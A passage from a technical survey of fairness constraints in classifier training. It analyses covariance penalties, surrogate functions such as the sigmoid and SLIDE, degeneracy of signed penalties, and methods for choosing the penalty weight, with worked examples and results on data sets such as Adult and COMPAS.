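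The model can reach zero covariance at a much lower loss by raising the scores of two correctly approved people in the second group from 1 to 31. This adds 2 × 30/100 = 0.6 to the group's mean, which makes the covariance zero without changing any decisions. The hinge loss stays the same, and the logarithmic loss falls slightly. A linear classifier can rarely raise just two people's scores this way, because changing its weights changes everyone else's score too. A strong penalty on large weights also discourages such high scores.

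Lohaus and colleagues did not apply the covariance constraint to deep neural networks, so their evidence about networks is indirect. A large network is flexible enough to learn the same shortcut, but gradient descent may not find it, since networks train on minibatches with a penalty instead of a hard constraint, and developers often stop training early.

### Upper and lower bounds

Zhang and colleagues tried to supply the missing guarantee by bounding the parity gap from both sides. (Later papers cite a 2019 version of this work under the name of Yongkai Wu, its first author.) If no score is exactly zero, the gap can be written as

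P(f > 0 | z = 1) + P(f < 0 | z = 0) − 1.

Each probability is the average of a step function that is 1 for cases on the relevant side of the threshold and 0 for the rest. The convex function κ(a) = max(a + 1, 0) is never below the step, so replacing the step with it gives an upper bound U on the gap. The concave function δ(a) = min(a, 1) is never above the step, so it gives a lower bound L. If training keeps U below a tolerance τ and L above −τ, the gap lies between −τ and τ. Both constraints are convex for a linear classifier.

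The upper and lower bounds usually conflict. On their artificial data, Lohaus and colleagues report that no solution existed for equal tolerances up to 1.13, or for upper tolerances up to 1.95 when the lower tolerance was zero. A parity gap cannot exceed 1, so the bounds left no solution even at some tolerances that every classifier satisfies.

The reason is visible in the formulas. Since κ(a) is at least a + 1 and δ(a) is at most a,

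U ≥ m₁ − m₀ + 1 and L ≤ m₁ − m₀ − 1.

The two bounds are therefore always at least 2 apart, which is the full width of the gap's possible range, −1 to 1. If the mean scores are equal, the bounds do not narrow that range.

Zhang and colleagues tighten the bounds by using the largest and smallest gaps that any classifier could have on the data, but the correction is too small. On Adult, it moves each bound by only 0.033. Both requirements can then hold only if the tolerance is at least 0.967, which is the largest possible gap, so the guarantee excludes no classifier. The same calculation for the Dutch census gives a minimum tolerance of 0.516, which is also the largest possible gap on that dataset.

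In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on these two data sets, the method nevertheless reached much smaller gaps than the covariance constraint. They varied the two tolerances and measured the resulting gap. The results are evidence that curved surrogates can work better than a linear one, but they don't depend on the guarantee.

The largest possible gap is also useful by itself because it limits the gap in decisions without involving scores. The classifier with this gap approves everyone whose features make z = 1 at least as likely as it is in the whole population. If district is the only feature in the loan example, this classifier approves everyone in A, and the gap is 60 points. A developer needs no fairness term if the largest possible gap is below their tolerance. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the values for sex in a version of Adult. The largest possible gap in that version was 0.046,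 and four standard classifiers all had gaps of 0.001 or less. In the real data, the features predict sex too well for this test to help.

Donini and colleagues offered a different bound, which adds a correction to the difference in mean scores. The correction is small if the average score in each group is close to the group's average decision, with decisions coded as 1 and −1. Lohaus and colleagues object that this condition is not convex, so training cannot easily enforce it. One can check the condition after training, but one can also compute the parity gap directly at that point.

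None of this contradicts Song and colleagues' theorem that minimising logistic loss plus a covariance term can give optimal decisions, because the function that gives those decisions need not have zero covariance. They also prove an inequality showing that as a model's penalised loss approaches the minimum, its decisions approach the optimum for the weighted sum of error and unfairness.

The loan example shows that optimal decisions can satisfy parity without zero covariance. With district as the only feature, their rule gives applicants in A a probability of 0.36 + 0.3λ and applicants in B a probability of 0.54 − 0.3λ. When λ is between 0.13 and 0.47, both probabilities are below one half, so the model refuses everyone and satisfies parity, but the covariance is zero only at λ = 0.3. Above 0.47, the model approves everyone in A and nobody in B, and the original gap of 60 points returns with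 the groups reversed.

### Matching variances as well as means

If equal means are too weak a condition, one remedy is to match more features of the two distributions. Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, add a constraint on the variances. For a linear classifier with weights θ, the variance of the scores in a group is θᵀΣθ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the group's features. The new constraint is

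−s ≤ θᵀ(Σ₁ − Σ₀)θ ≤ s,

with s chosen by the developer.

Matching the groups' score variances as well as their means helps most when the scores are roughly normal. If the scores are exactly normal, equal means and variances make the two distributions identical. If only the means are equal, the rates of positive decisions can still differ. For example, if both groups have normal scores with a mean of −1 but standard deviations of 1 and 2, a decision threshold of 0 gives positive rates of 16% and 31%.

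For other distributions, the remedy can leave the parity gap unchanged. The scores 1, 1, 1, −3 and −1, −1, −1, 3 both have a variance of 3, so they satisfy the new constraint despite a parity gap of 50 points. The two groups with 60% and 40% positive decisions also satisfy it, since both have a variance of 6. Matching the third moment, the average cubed score, would rule out the first pair, because that average is −6 in one group and 6 in the other. Each additional moment makes the constraint stricter and harder to estimate from a small group.

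The variance constraint also makes the problem non-convex. One group usually varies more in some directions of the feature space and the other group in others, so the expression in the middle of the constraint is the difference of two convex functions. Olfat and Aswani separate the two kinds of direction with an eigenvalue decomposition, then apply the same kind of convex-concave procedure that Zafar and colleagues used for error rates. Here too, the procedure finds only a local optimum.

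Olfat and Aswani judged fairness by the largest gap at any threshold, because someone who wanted to discriminate could choose the threshold that did so. The covariance constraint has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on a threshold. But equal means only make the gaps cancel over all thresholds, and the gap at a particular threshold can still be large, so Olfat and Aswani looked for something stronger.

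The experiments compared linear support vector machines with and without the variance constraint on two data sets. One had 6,497 wines, with a good rating as the target and colour as the attribute. The other was German Credit, with default as the target and renting or owning a home as the attribute. A mild variance constraint often improved both fairness and accuracy over the covariance constraint alone. A strong one improved fairness further but generally reduced accuracy. The experiments did not include flexible classifiers, where the covariance constraint works least well.

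### Judging a model by its measured gap

A developer can also use covariance only as a training aid and judge the finished model by its parity gap on fresh data. This requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Bendekgey and Sudderth choose the penalty weight this way.

Lohaus and colleagues tested two ways of choosing a model's settings that account for the fairness gap. One picked the fairest settings among those with at least 90% of the best accuracy. The other picked the most accurate settings among those with a gap below 0.05. Both tended to make the covariance-constrained classifiers fairer than choosing for accuracy alone. Lohaus and colleagues still preferred not to rely on such procedures, because they make it unclear whether the fairness came from the constraint or from choosing a simpler model. That is a reasonable objection to crediting the constraint, but it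 matters less to a lender who needs one acceptable model.

A developer can select only from the models that training has produced. If a flexible network satisfies the penalty through a few large scores at every penalty weight, there may be no candidate with a small gap. The measured gap also has sampling error. With 500 test cases per group and approval rates near 50%, its standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of 6 points. The measurement holds only for the threshold the developer used, so a lender who later changes the threshold has to measure the gap again.

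## Extreme scores, training failure and bounded replacements

A covariance penalty compares the groups' mean scores, so one person with a score of 50 counts as much as 50 people with scores of 1. A few extreme scores can therefore account for most of the penalty while barely affecting the groups' rates of positive decisions. If the penalty is signed, they can also make training fail. Most proposed replacements use a surrogate that levels off, which reduces the effect of very high and very low scores on the penalty.

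### The surrogate gap

For any surrogate φ, the parity gap equals the difference between the groups' averages of φ(f) plus a remainder, the surrogate gap:

(1/N₁) Σ_{i: zᵢ=1} [ŷᵢ − φ(f(xᵢ))] − (1/N₀) Σ_{i: zᵢ=0} [ŷᵢ − φ(f(xᵢ))].

A penalty lowers only the difference in averages. With the raw score as the surrogate φ, an approved person with a score of 50 contributes 1 − 50 = −49 to their group's sum. In a group of 100 people, this person moves the surrogate gap by 0.49. If φ stays between 0 and 1, nobody in that group can move the gap by more than 0.01.

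Yao and colleagues measured how common such scores are. They trained logistic regression on 70% of each data set, with and without a covariance constraint of zero, and drew boxplots of the scores for the remaining 30%. They call the outliers in these boxplots large-margin points. These points made up 7.61% of Adult, 5.12% of COMPAS and 0.82% of Bank. Nearly all of them had positive predictions, while the scores of cases with negative predictions stayed fairly close to the threshold.

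People with extreme scores are the least likely to have their decisions change, yet they account for much of the difference in mean scores. A model can satisfy the constraint by lowering the scores of the clearest approvals in one group. The difference in means is also unstable, because a few more extreme cases in a new sample can shift it considerably.

Extreme feature values cause the same problem by changing the penalty's slope with respect to the weights. For a linear classifier, the slope for each weight is proportional to the difference between the groups' means for that feature. In a group of 200 people, a single value of 1,000 moves the mean by about 5.

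Bendekgey and Sudderth demonstrate this with logistic regression on artificial points whose two coordinates are mostly below 15. The unconstrained model was 89% accurate and had a parity gap of 0.33. A linear penalty strong enough to reduce the gap to 0.03 lowered accuracy to 74%. They then added one positively labelled point from the disadvantaged group at (1,000, 1,000). The unconstrained model did not change, since it already classified the point correctly. The penalised model's accuracy fell to 53% at the same gap. With the log-sigmoid sum described later, a penalty that is bounded below, accuracy stayed at 74%. When the outlier belonged to the favoured group instead, no model's boundary moved.

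A developer could find and delete a point like this in a table of features, but a neural network computes its own features and can produce extreme values from ordinary inputs.

### When the objective has no minimum

The signed penalty has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it indefinitely. Bendekgey and Sudderth prove that this happens once the penalty weight passes a critical value. They call the failure degeneracy. Their penalty is the difference in mean scores, so the objective is

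J = (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ(m₁ − m₀),

with the groups labelled so that the unconstrained model favours z = 1.

Let h be the value of one feature, or of one unit in the network's last hidden layer, and let w be its output weight. Suppose h is never negative. The groups' average values of h are μ₁ and μ₀, with μ₁ the larger. Cases with a positive label make up a share p₊ of all cases, and their average value of h is μ₊.

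Now lower w by 1. Every score falls by that case's value of h, so the penalty falls by λ(μ₁ − μ₀). The predictive loss falls for cases with a negative label. For a case with a positive label, it rises by at most h, because the logarithmic loss never has a slope steeper than 1. Averaged over all cases, the loss therefore rises by at most p₊μ₊. The total falls whenever the penalty's reduction is larger, which is the case for any λ above

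λ* = p₊μ₊/(μ₁ − μ₀).

Suppose a quarter of the cases have positive labels, the feature averages 0.2 among them, and the group averages are 0.3 and 0.1. The threshold for λ is then 0.25 × 0.2/(0.3 − 0.1) = 0.25. With λ = 0.3, lowering w by 1 adds at most 0.05 to the loss and takes 0.06 off the penalty. The objective therefore falls by at least 0.01 per unit, and w decreases without limit. With λ = 0.2, the penalty falls by only 0.04 per unit, while the loss eventually rises by nearly 0.05, so w stops decreasing.

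If the feature is higher in the disadvantaged group, training raises w instead, at the expense of the cases with negative labels. The threshold is then the share of negative cases times the feature's average among them, divided by μ₀ − μ₁. Each feature has its own threshold, and the lowest applies to the whole model. For equality of opportunity, the formula is the same except that the group averages in the denominator include only the cases whose error rates the developer wants to equalise.

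These thresholds are for a penalty on the difference in means. For a penalty on the covariance, the thresholds are these values divided by p(1−p), where p is the share of cases with z = 1. With groups of equal size, a threshold of 0.25 becomes 1.

In *Supplement*, the appendix with their proofs, Bendekgey and Sudderth extend the theorem to features that can be negative. A penalty on large weights stops w from diverging, but w may still grow large enough to ruin the predictions.

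### How a network can lower the threshold

In logistic regression, the data determine the features and therefore the threshold, whereas a deep network learns its features. According to the formula, a learned feature is dangerous if it is common in the favoured group and rare among people with positive labels.

In the extreme case, a hidden unit responds only to members of the favoured group with negative labels. Its average among positive cases is zero, so its threshold is also zero, and any positive λ makes the objective fall without limit. Lowering the unit's weight also reduces the predictive loss, because the people it affects should have low scores. If the model already rejected them, no decision changes. A network large enough to memorise its training data can learn such a unit, although gradient descent may not find it before training ends.

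The rule of Song and colleagues described earlier, σ(f) = q − λ(s − z̄), leads to the same limit by another route. Here q is again the share of people with the same features who have positive labels, and s the share with z = 1. The right-hand side has to stay between 0 and 1. For people with s above z̄, λ can therefore be at most

q/(s − z̄).

For people with s below z̄, the limit is (1 − q)/(z̄ − s). The largest admissible λ is the smallest of these limits over almost everyone in the population. This maximum equals the threshold of a hidden unit that responds only to the people in question, once that threshold is converted to a covariance penalty.

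In the earlier example, with z̄ = 0.5, q = 0.6 and s = 0.8, the limit was 2. If the features also single out people with q = 0.1 and s = 0.9, the limit drops to 0.25. More informative features can therefore narrow the range of usable penalty weights.

### Absolute and squared penalties

The theorem applies only to the signed penalty. An absolute or squared covariance cannot be negative, and neither can the predictive loss, so their sum is bounded below by zero and cannot diverge in this way.

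The surrogate gap remains, though. The same hidden unit can lower the scores of refused people in the favoured group until the two groups' mean scores are equal. The absolute or squared penalty is then zero and has no further effect, but the parity gap is unchanged. This failure is harder to notice than divergence because the predictive loss looks normal and the penalty appears to have worked.

The signed penalty can push the covariance past zero to close the gap, but the developer may reach the critical weight first.

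### Collapse in the experiments

Bendekgey and Sudderth found the predicted collapse even in logistic regression. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the lowest threshold was about 0.066 and came from a single yes-or-no feature for working in protective services. Since roughly two thirds of people in Adult are men, this corresponds to about 0.30 for a covariance penalty. Above the threshold, the feature's weight diverged and the average log-likelihood became very poor.

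The problem hardly affected accuracy. Only 4% of the people had this occupation, so giving all of them extremely low scores could cause only a small number of extra errors. A developer who tracked only accuracy and the parity gap could have missed the problem. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for degeneracy, so failure could begin earlier, but on Adult it began where the formula predicted.

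They then trained deep networks on three larger data sets:

| Data set | Task | Training data | Starting point | Result with the linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smiling or not | 162,770 images | Random weights | Collapsed almost immediately |
| Faces of the World | Smiling or not | 6,171 images | Network already trained on CelebA | Less severe degeneracy |
| Yelp | At least four stars or fewer | Drawn from 337,723 reviews | Pre-trained BERT language model | Less severe degeneracy |

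The sensitive attribute was sex or gender in all three. On CelebA, the average log-likelihood was about 1,000 times worse than with the alternative surrogates. Bendekgey and Sudderth conjecture that pre-training keeps a network from learning features that are useful only for reducing the penalty.

That is plausible, especially for Faces of the World, where freezing the first two layers also limited what the network could learn. However, the experiments don't isolate the effect of pre-training, because they also differ in the data and the length of training, and Yelp used a different kind of network. A direct test would be to train the same network on CelebA with and without pre-training. Bendekgey and Sudderth also used a single split of each data set and reported no error bars for the networks, because of the computation that training required.

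The comparison on Faces of the World included SearchFair, a kernel method by Lohaus and colleagues. Its training problem is convex, but it was much less accurate than the networks.

### Surrogates that level off

In the general version of the theorem, when training lowers w, the threshold is p₊μ₊ divided by the product of the difference in group averages and the surrogate's slope at very low scores. When training raises w, the formula uses the slope at very high scores instead. A replacement therefore needs a slope of zero at both extremes, so that the penalty cannot cause this divergence.

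| Surrogate | φ(f) | Slope at very low scores | Slope at very high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | f | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | max(0, f) | 0 | 1 |
| Log-sigmoid | log(1 + e^f) | 0 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | σ(f) | 0 | 0 |
| Scaled sigmoid | σ(wf) | 0 | 0 |
| SLIDE | 0 up to f = 0, then f/τ, then 1 from f = τ | 0 | 0 |

From here on, w is the steepness of the scaled sigmoid, no longer an output weight.

The ReLU surrogate ignores negative scores. Applied to cases with a negative label, it is Zafar and colleagues' covariance over false positives. It grows without limit at high scores, but it is safe when λ is small enough. Let b be the share of all cases that have a negative label and belong to the group with the lower false positive rate. Raising a high score in this group by 1 lowers the penalty by λ/(bN) and raises the average loss by about 1/N, so it reduces the total loss only if λ exceeds b. If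 b is 0.3, the penalty cannot diverge below λ = 0.3, whatever features the network learns.

Above that value, degeneracy can occur, and Bendekgey and Sudderth observed it with ReLU on COMPAS. The surrogate's slope also jumps at zero, which slows training. Over five random splits, convergence took about ten times as long with this kind of surrogate as with the smooth log-sigmoid ones. A small ReLU penalty also does not guarantee similar false positive rates.

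The **log-sigmoid difference** uses the function log(1 + e^f), which is the logarithmic loss of a case with a negative label. If the developer uses it to equalise false positive rates, adding the penalty to the loss is equivalent to ordinary training with reweighted cases. Suppose 40% of all cases are negatives from the group with the higher false positive rate and 30% are negatives from the other group. With λ = 0.06, the first group's negatives get a weight of 1 + 0.06/0.4 = 1.15, and the second group's get 1 − 0.06/0.3 = 0.8. Positive cases keep a weight of 1.

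For demographic parity, Bendekgey and Sudderth also use the loss of positive cases, with its sign reversed. If the groups are equal in size and λ is 0.1, negative cases in the favoured group and positive cases in the other group get a weight of 1.2, and all other cases get 0.8. A false approval then adds more to the loss in the favoured group than in the other group, and a false refusal adds less.

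If no weight is negative, the objective is bounded below, and for logistic regression it is also convex. In the first example, the weights meet this condition up to λ = 0.3. Beyond that, the second group's negative examples have negative weights, so misclassifying them lowers the objective and training could diverge, though Bendekgey and Sudderth never saw it diverge.

The method performed very well in their experiments and requires little change to the training code, but no value of the penalty guarantees a small parity gap, and the developer has to find the weights by training at several values of λ. An older method by Kamiran and Calders computes weights from the data before training, so that label and group are independent in the weighted data. In the same experiments, it often reduced the gap only slightly.

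**Log-sigmoid sum.** This version is meant to supply the missing guarantee. It uses the earlier expression for the parity gap: the share of the favoured group that the model approves plus the share of the other group that it refuses, minus 1. Bendekgey and Sudderth replace each yes-or-no with a smooth function that is never smaller:

(mean of log₂(1 + e^f) where z = 1) + (mean of log₂(1 + e^(−f)) where z = 0) − 1.

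If this expression is at most ε, so is the parity gap. Because it cannot fall below −1, degeneracy is impossible at any λ.

However, the guarantee on the gap is very demanding. As with the earlier convex upper bound, equal mean scores make the expression at least 1, which guarantees nothing because no parity gap exceeds 1. To certify a gap of zero when the two means are equally far from the threshold, the favoured group's mean must be −0.88 or lower and the other group's 0.88 or higher. The bound also limits the gap in only one direction, so it would allow a large gap in favour of the originally disadvantaged group.

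In practice, Bendekgey and Sudderth choose λ by the measured gap, not by the bound, so the remaining benefit is protection against divergence. But the log-likelihood was worse than with the log-sigmoid difference. They suspect that the penalty discourages confident scores, even correct ones.

**Sigmoid.** The sigmoid stays between 0 and 1 and levels off at both ends, so degeneracy cannot occur either. Because 2σ(f) is at least 1 for every approved case, the sum above also shows that the parity gap is at most 2D + 1, where D is the favoured group's mean probability minus the other group's. A small gap is as hard to certify with this bound as with the previous one. At D = 0 the bound only limits the gap to 1, and certifying a gap of zero requires D = −0.5.

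The sigmoid is not convex, so even logistic regression can end in a poor local minimum. It also has almost no gradient for confident predictions, as shown earlier for penalties on the probability. On the image and text data, it was slightly less accurate than the log-sigmoid difference.

### The scaled sigmoid and its bound

An ordinary sigmoid still has a sizeable surrogate gap near the threshold, because it counts a score of 0.1 as about half an approval. Yao and colleagues make the sigmoid steeper by multiplying the score f by a number w, which gives σ(wf). As w grows, σ(wf) approaches the yes-or-no decision.

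They also claim that the parity gap is at most ε/2 + γ if every score is far enough from the threshold that σ(w|f|) is at least 1 − γ, and the groups' averages of σ(wf) differ by at most ε. This bound is too small. Suppose the model approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and every score is extreme. Then γ is almost zero and both ε and the parity gap are 0.2, but the formula gives a bound of about 0.1.

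The error comes from a step in the proof that assumes φ(−f) = −φ(f). This is false for σ(wf) but true for 2σ(wf) − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. The bound ε/2 + γ is correct if one measures both ε and γ on this second function.

For σ(wf) itself, each decision differs from the surrogate by at most γ. Each group's average is therefore off by at most γ, and the difference between the averages by at most 2γ, so

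|parity gap| ≤ ε + 2γ.

Khatti and colleagues restate the theorem with a bound of ε + γ, which is also too small. If the surrogate is 0.9 for everyone in one group and 0.1 for everyone in the other, ε is 0.8 and γ is 0.1. Their bound is then 0.9, but the parity gap is 1, the largest value the corrected formula allows.

A few scores may lie closer to the threshold than the condition permits. Yao and colleagues add ½(1/N₁ + 1/N₀) to their bound for each exception, and the same term is valid in the corrected bound. With 1,000 people per group, 50 exceptions add 0.05. The raw score has no comparable bound, because it can be arbitrarily far from 0 and 1.

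A larger w makes the condition much easier to meet but removes most of the gradient. For γ = 0.05, every score has to be at least 2.94/w from zero, which is 2.94 for w = 1 and 0.18 for w = 16. But at a score of 1, the surrogate's slope is 0.20 for w = 1 and about 0.000002 for w = 16. With w = 16, the penalty therefore affects almost nobody outside a narrow band around the threshold.

Khatti and colleagues use a different steep function, which they call a smoothed step. They start with a straight ramp that rises from 0 at a score of −0.5 to 1 at 0.5. They round its two corners by replacing max(t, 0) with (t + √(t² + μ))/2, where a smaller μ gives a sharper corner. Multiplying the score by 10 narrows the ramp to between −0.05 and 0.05. In their experiments, this often worked better than the sigmoid.

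### How the surrogates compared

Yao and colleagues tested the surrogates as penalties on a linear classifier. The table, from their appendix, gives accuracy and the average size of the parity gap on test data, with the gap's standard deviation.

| Surrogate | Adult | Bank | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 83.8%, 0.182 ± 0.018 | 91.0%, 0.192 ± 0.003 | 66.6%, 0.281 ± 0.035 |
| Linear | 81.0%, 0.060 ± 0.020 | 89.2%, 0.037 ± 0.041 | 63.6%, 0.039 ± 0.022 |
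| Log-sigmoid | 80.8%, 0.052 ± 0.025 | 89.4%, 0.043 ± 0.038 | 62.9%, 0.039 ± 0.021 |
| Hinge | 80.8%, 0.051 ± 0.025 | 89.1%, 0.035 ± 0.037 | 62.5%, 0.033 ± 0.021 |
| Sigmoid | 80.2%, 0.033 ± 0.011 | 88.9%, 0.021 ± 0.044 | 62.9%, 0.034 ± 0.013 |
| Scaled sigmoid | 80.5%, 0.029 ± 0.010 | 88.9%, 0.014 ± 0.031 | 62.7%, 0.030 ± 0.018 |

The hinge surrogate is max(f + 1, 0), which Yao and colleagues credit to a 2019 paper by Yongkai Wu, Lu Zhang and Xintao Wu.

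The clearest result in the table is on Adult, where the scaled sigmoid halved the gap left by the linear penalty but lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. On COMPAS, the differences between the surrogates are smaller than the standard deviations. On Bank, the standard deviations are mostly larger than the gaps. About 89% of the clients in Bank did not subscribe, so a classifier that predicted "no" for everyone would be about as accurate as the two sigmoid versions and have no gap.

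The scaled sigmoid also had an advantage in tuning. Yao and colleagues chose w from five values based on fairness on a validation set with 5% of the data. For COMPAS, this is about 260 people, so the measured fairness gap has a standard error of up to 6 percentage points and is a poor guide to the best w.

Even so, the linear penalty removed most of the original gap on all three data sets. The surrogate gap was much less harmful here than in Lohaus and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, and one would expect a covariance penalty to work best with linear classifiers on tabular data.

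Yao and colleagues also propose balanced surrogates, a method for correcting a surrogate during training. It multiplies φ for the group with z = 0 by a factor chosen so that the difference between the groups' averages equals the measured parity gap. Suppose the average scores are 0.5 and 0.4, a difference of 0.1, but the parity gap is 0.3. A factor of 0.5 changes the difference to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The model is then trained again and the factor recomputed, until the factor settles.

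This lowered the linear penalty's gap from 0.060 to 0.053 on Adult and by less on the other two data sets. For the scaled sigmoid on Adult, it raised the gap from 0.029 to 0.037. The correction removes the surrogate gap only for the current model, and the gap can return in the next round of training.

### SLIDE

*SLIDE* (Kim, Ohn and colleagues, 2022) proposes a surrogate that matches the decision exactly except in a narrow band of scores. The surrogate is 0 for scores up to 0, rises linearly to 1 at τ, and stays at 1 for higher scores. Only people with scores between 0 and τ contribute to the surrogate gap.

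Since SLIDE can only undercount approvals, the surrogate differs from the true parity gap by at most the larger of the two groups' shares of scores in the band. If 3% of one group and 5% of the other have scores in the band, the surrogate is within 5 percentage points of the true gap. A developer can calculate this bound after training.

Kim and colleagues prove a related result for large samples. If τ shrinks at a suitable rate as the data set grows, and scores are not concentrated just above the threshold, a model that satisfies the SLIDE constraint on its training data will come arbitrarily close to satisfying the real constraint on new data. They recommend estimating the band's possible effect and switching to another method if that effect exceeds about 10% of the measured unfairness.

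The drawback is that the penalty's gradient is zero outside the band, so it has no direct effect on the score of a refused person, even one just below the threshold. The penalty changes their score only through the network weights they share with people who were narrowly approved. The function is also non-convex, so Kim and colleagues trained several networks from different random starting weights and kept the fairest.

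They trained networks with one hidden layer on the Adult, Bank and Law data sets. Law covers law students, with race as the sensitive attribute. They chose λ so that all methods had similar accuracy on validation data, and averaged the results over three random splits. The table gives the parity gaps on test data.

| Data set | Covariance | Linear | Hinge | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
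| Bank | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Law | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

SLIDE had the smallest gap each time, although its lead over the hinge on Bank is within the reported variation. Varying τ between 0.01 and 0.2 made little difference. Starting from the hinge solution instead of random weights gave larger gaps on all three data sets.

The covariance and linear surrogates in the first two columns differ only by a constant factor, which the choice of λ should absorb, so comparing them helps check how much such comparisons can establish. On Bank, their gaps still differ by 1.3 percentage points, more than twice SLIDE's largest lead over the hinge, and their accuracies differ by 0.7 points.

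## Choosing the penalty weight or enforcing a bound

A bounded surrogate stops the penalty from diverging, but the developer still has to decide how strong the penalty should be. Most developers have a target, such as a parity gap below 5 percentage points, but they cannot specify it through the penalty weight λ. They can search for a weight that meets the target, let training adjust the weight, or return to an explicit bound.

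### When a bound has a matching weight

Let V(c) be the lowest training loss a model can reach with a covariance of at most c in size. Training with a penalty then amounts to minimising V(c) + λc over all values of c. At the minimum the slope is zero, so

λ = −V′(c).

The weight that matches a bound, known as its Lagrange multiplier, is the rate at which the loss falls as the developer loosens the bound. Suppose the lowest loss achievable under a bound of c is V(c) = 0.40 + (0.2 − c)² for c up to 0.2, where 0.2 is the covariance of the unconstrained model. A bound of 0.1 then matches λ = 0.2, and a bound of zero matches λ = 0.4 or anything larger.

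In a convex problem, V never bends downwards, so every bound has a matching weight. The developer still can't calculate that weight in advance, because V is unknown until someone has trained the models. In a neural network the curve can bulge, as in this sketch:

```
loss
0.52 | C      *
0.50 |      .         B
0.48 |           .         *
0.46 |                .       *
0.44 |                     .     *
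0.42 |                          .  *
0.40 |                               A
     +-----------------------------------
       0             0.15           0.30   covariance
```

The asterisks mark the best available models, and the dots mark the straight line from C to A. The penalised objective is 0.40 + 0.30λ for A, 0.50 + 0.15λ for B and 0.52 for C. B has a lower objective than C only if λ is below 0.13, and a lower one than A only if λ is above 0.67, so no weight makes B the minimum. The minimum is A when λ is below 0.4 and C when it is above. A bound of 0.15 selects B, provided the training algorithm can find it.

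A lender could also toss a coin for each applicant to choose between A and C. The average covariance would be 0.15 and the average loss 0.46, which is better than B, but two identical applicants could get different decisions.

### Searching for a weight

Practitioners usually train a model at each of several weights and compare the models on validation data. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, show that the useful range of weights can be narrow. They predicted income in Virginia and penalised differences in average predictive loss between five marital-status groups, aiming to keep each group's average loss within 0.05 of the mean.

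| Penalty weight | Validation loss | Largest excess over the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |

A grid that jumped from 0.3 to 0.5 would have missed the best choice. In a second task, with a penalty from the fairret library, raising the weight from 2 to 3 increased the loss from 0.42 to 0.54. At a weight of 4, the loss was 0.68, close to the 0.7 of an untrained network. These penalties are not covariances, but a covariance penalty requires the same kind of search. Using a separate weight for each attribute multiplies the number of runs.

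Lohaus and colleagues found that linear relaxations could leave large gaps, and proposed SearchFair, which replaces the grid with a binary search over λ. Its penalty is a convex approximation of the signed parity gap, and it adds a term on the squared model weights. The search first trains models at λ = 0 and λ = 1 and checks that their parity gaps have opposite signs. Each round then trains a model at the midpoint and keeps the half of the interval whose ends have gaps of opposite signs. Ten rounds shrink the interval to about a thousandth of its original width, and the method returns the end with the smaller gap.

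This works if the parity gap changes continuously with λ, because a gap that is positive at one end and negative at the other must then be zero somewhere between. Lohaus and colleagues prove continuity under several conditions. The most demanding is strong convexity, which means that the objective curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. It then has a single minimum, which moves only slightly when λ changes slightly. The squared-weight term ensures strong convexity for their kernel classifiers. Another condition is that almost nobody has a score of exactly zero, since otherwise many people's decisions could change at once.

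Neural networks do not satisfy the convexity condition. Their training objective can have many minima, and adding squared weights to it generally does not remove the extra ones. In the sketch, the best model switches from A to C at λ = 0.4. If A favours one group and C slightly favours the other, the search will converge on 0.4 without producing a model with equal rates. Different random starting weights can also change the sign of the gap at a given λ and send the search into the wrong half. A developer can still try the search on a network, but the guarantee does not apply.

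Even for kernel classifiers, the theorem does not bound the loss of accuracy. It also applies to the gap in the whole population, while the search can measure only the gap in the data.

### Adjusting the weight during training

Padala and Gujar, in *FNNC* (2020), avoid the outer search by treating λ as something to train. For demographic parity, their objective on a minibatch is

L + λ(|m₁ − m₀| − ε),

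where L is the predictive loss, m₁ and m₀ are the groups' mean predicted probabilities, and ε is the tolerance. Up to a constant factor, this is a covariance penalty on the probability with a target attached. Each iteration takes a downhill step for the network's weights and an uphill step for λ:

λ ← λ + η(|m₁ − m₀| − ε).

With a step size η of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.01 and a difference of 0.11, λ rises by 0.01 per iteration. Once the difference drops below the tolerance, λ falls, but it must stay at or above zero because a negative weight would reward disparity.

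In a convex problem, this procedure can converge to the multiplier that matches the tolerance. In the sketch, with a bound of 0.15, it could instead cycle between models A and C. Model A exceeds the bound, so λ rises past 0.4 and training moves to C. C is well below the bound, so λ falls and training returns to A. Padala and Gujar acknowledge that their method finds local minima at best because the problem is non-convex.

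Minibatch noise causes a further problem at tight tolerances. The experiments used minibatches of 500 or 1,000 cases. Suppose a batch of 500 contains equal numbers from two groups whose predictions have the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The absolute difference in batch means averages about 0.02. This exceeds ε = 0.01, one of the tolerances tested, so λ would tend to keep rising even though the model already treats the groups alike.

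They also tried to prove that a tolerance met in training carries over to new data. For demographic parity and equalized odds, the expected violation exceeds its training average by at most a term of order

√(RD log(WBSDL)/B),

where R is the number of hidden layers, D the number of parameters, B the number of batches and S the batch size. W and L limit the size of the weights and outputs. The term goes to zero as B grows, but it is far too large to be useful here. With 90 input features, their smallest network has about 14,000 parameters, and Adult has about 90 batches of 500. The square root of RD/B alone is then about 18, while a parity gap cannot exceed 1.

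The p%-rule has no such bound. If the groups' mean probabilities are both 0.001, their ratio is 1, but raising one to 0.002 halves the ratio. Two nearly identical classifiers can therefore score very differently.

The measured results are more encouraging than the theory. In a comparison that replaced the usual loss with one giving both labels equal importance, the average test gaps on four data sets were within tolerance. They were 0.027 on Adult and 0.011 on a credit-default data set, where the tolerance was 0.05, and 0.147 on COMPAS and 0.183 on the communities data, where the tolerance was 0.20.

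### Hard constraints on smooth surrogates

Khatti and colleagues argue for restoring the explicit bound and changing what it applies to. Because a bound on covariance does not limit the parity gap, they constrain averages of the sigmoid or their smoothed step instead. Writing s₁ and s₀ for the groups' averages, they require

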